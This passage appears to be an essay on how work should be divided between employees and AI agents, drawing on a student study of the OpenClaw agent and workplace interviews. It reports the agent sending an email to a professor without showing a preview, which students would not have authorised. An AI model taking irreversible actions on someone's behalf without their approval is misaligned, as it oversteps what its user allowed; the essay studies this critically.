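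Pochampally and colleagues' own experiment was about how people feel after an agent has acted. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to:

- find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents
- write and send an email to a professor
- compare three internship offers
- plan a two-day schedule
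- check which version of an assignment to submit, and whether anything was missing

After each task, students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5. Their trust fell most sharply for the email, to 3.10, and this was also the task where they most wanted the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65. Students didn't react the same way to the assignment, although its stakes were higher.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for students' dissatisfaction that the agent had done something they wouldn't have authorised. Students felt it when the agent acted without showing a preview, even when they rated the result a success. A complaints handler might feel the same on discovering that a good apology has already gone out under their name.

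The researchers think that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else. That is plausible, but the email was the only task in which the agent contacted anyone. In the assignment task, it only checked the files, and the student could look at them again before submitting. Five tasks are too few to separate the effects of irreversibility, visibility, and the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

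The students also hadn't chosen to delegate, since the researchers told them to use the agent for every task. People who choose to delegate an email might regret it less, because they expected the agent to send it, or more, because they have only themselves to blame. Regret wasn't one of the seven scales, so the researchers inferred it from other answers and written comments.

Still, a preview is an easy precaution. A rule requiring the agent to ask before contacting anyone would have applied to the email but not to the other four tasks.

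### Automation from above and experiments from below

Researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). All 58 are Anthropic customers, so Anthropic has an interest in the answers, and the sample leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for variety, so their figures don't describe the economy as a whole.

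Managers can change an entire process at once. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. No reviewer could have made that change alone, and few would have had a reason to suggest it.

But Faisal reports that pushes from above could make staff worry about their jobs and surveillance, and could lead experts to resist a new process that depended on them. The worry about surveillance had some basis, because managers used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question staff about drops in efficiency as they happened, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

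Employees who experiment can find uses that a manager would not think of. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a tool to monitor filtration rates. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had been doing by hand.

Letting people choose how they use AI can make work for others, though. At one firm, enthusiasts sent the IT team AI-generated instructions, in one case seven pages long. Generating them may take the sender seconds, but the recipient has to work out what they mean. Software that people build for themselves with AI also needs someone to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after adding up the costs.

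Employees may also keep their discoveries to themselves. One executive found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had reason to be secretive, since Huxiu reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. If a manager responds to every saved hour by assigning another hour of work, employees will stop reporting the time they save, and the manager will have worse information for deciding how to divide the work.

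The uses of AI that companies valued most involved reorganising work. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process, while others moved staff to tasks that AI couldn't do, such as judging a sale. Reorganising seems to need both managers, who can change people's roles, and employees, who know where the work goes wrong. However, interviewees mostly estimated the value of these uses themselves, and a company that has put effort into reorganising has a reason to think it was worthwhile.

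The interviews are therefore much better evidence of what people at work disagree about than of which approach works better. An independent comparison would help, but the effects on workers are still hard to determine. In *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT study of more than twenty companies, Armstrong and Shah (2026) call the effect of new technologies on job quality largely unclear.

### Arguments for letting the person choose

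People who answer for a result should have some control over how it comes about. If the handler has to explain a wrong refund to an angry customer, it seems unfair to make them use an AI they don't trust. An employer who chooses the AI can respond by also taking responsibility for its errors, for instance by promising not to blame handlers for them. That is a good answer if the employer keeps the promise, but not if the handler's name stays on the decision and their manager still counts the errors against them.

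People can also value doing the work itself. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and some of them missed the hands-on work that AI had taken over. An employer could reply that it pays for complaints to be answered, whether or not the handler enjoys answering them, and that a colleague has to deal with the queue while the handler polishes a letter. This reply seems right but incomplete. It means that workers can bargain for tasks they enjoy, as they do over hours and holidays, but that their enjoyment doesn't give them a veto over how the work is divided.

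The argument from learning is stronger, because employers have less reason to protect skills that workers can take elsewhere. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts once executives could query its databases with AI. Juniors had learned what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Anthropic's engineers also worried about losing mentorship.

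But free choice doesn't guarantee learning, because a busy beginner may hand over the tasks they most need to practise. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, cites evidence that moderate support works better than full automation when people are trying to learn. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews dealt with this risk to learning by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, which may have protected the juniors better than letting each of them choose. Learning is therefore a reason to guarantee people practice, whoever decides how they get it.

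Privacy supports personal choice most clearly when the information is the person's own. Only the person who wrote a therapy journal should decide whether an agent reads it. At work, much of the sensitive information belongs to other people. A parent who writes in about a child's burn hasn't agreed to let an agent read the medical details, even if that would save the handler time, so privacy limits the handler's choice as well as the employer's.

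### Arguments against it

If every handler divides the work differently, two customers with the same broken kettle might get £25 from the AI and £40 from a person. Free choice of tools isn't the only source of unfairness, since handlers also differed before they had AI. The usual remedy is to set a standard for the result and let handlers choose the method. This works well for refunds, which the shop can compare, but less well for letters of condolence, because it's hard to tell whether two replies are equally good.

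Letting people choose their tasks can also be expensive. Suppose the handler prefers to write letters by hand, which takes 15 minutes a day longer than checking the AI's drafts. At £20 an hour, that costs the shop £5 a day, or £1,100 over 220 working days. If replacing a handler who quits costs £5,000, better retention covers the extra cost only if the choice lowers the handler's yearly chance of quitting by at least 22 percentage points. Writing a few letters probably wouldn't lower it that much, so the shop would need a further benefit, such as a handler who can still write when the AI fails, or staff who accept slightly lower pay for a more pleasant job.

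People also often choose badly, as the experiments on delegating images showed. An employer who has never answered a complaint may choose worse, but employers can measure results across thousands of cases, which a single handler can't. The comparison with the patient fails here, because a patient who refuses treatment mostly harms themselves, while a handler who keeps the wrong cases harms customers. When bad choices harm other people, evidence of them is a good reason to restrict the choice.

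Competition is the hardest objection to answer. If a rival automates everything and charges less, the shop could close and the handler could lose the freedom to choose, even if the employer wants to protect it.

Competition favors full automation only if it is still cheaper after counting the cost of its failures, and for some work it won't be. Where it is cheaper, a single firm can't protect its workers' choices for long, but a law that applies to all of its competitors could. It could, for example, require a person to decide every claim involving an injury. Customers would pay for this through higher prices, so supporters would have to show that customers or workers gain enough in return. Foreign competitors might also escape the law.

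So far, competition seems to have affected hiring more than existing jobs. Neely reports that two-thirds of the companies Anthropic interviewed were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating a position that someone held. Giving employees more say would not help people these companies never hire. It could hurt them if current staff keep their favourite tasks and give the AI the ones a beginner would have done.

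### Which decisions belong to whom

These arguments give workers, employers and developers a claim to different decisions. Developers can see how their systems fail across many users, so they are well placed to block actions that would harm outsiders and to set cautious defaults. They know much less about which parts of a job a worker finds worth doing. They also tend to earn more when people delegate more, which is a reason to be wary of new defaults that give the AI more freedom, even if tests support them.

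Employers have the best claim to set standards, limit access to customers' data and decide who answers for mistakes. They can also insist on a particular division when they can show that it matters to customers or costs much less. A manager's general belief that AI is faster shouldn't be enough to justify this, because checking its work and dealing with its failures often use up the time saved.

Workers have the strongest claim to choose the division of work when the choice makes little difference to anyone else. If the handler's letters and the AI's satisfy customers equally well and take about as long, including the time the handler spends checking the AI's drafts, the shop loses nothing by letting the handler decide. One handler might keep the letters and hand over the weekly report, while another does the reverse.
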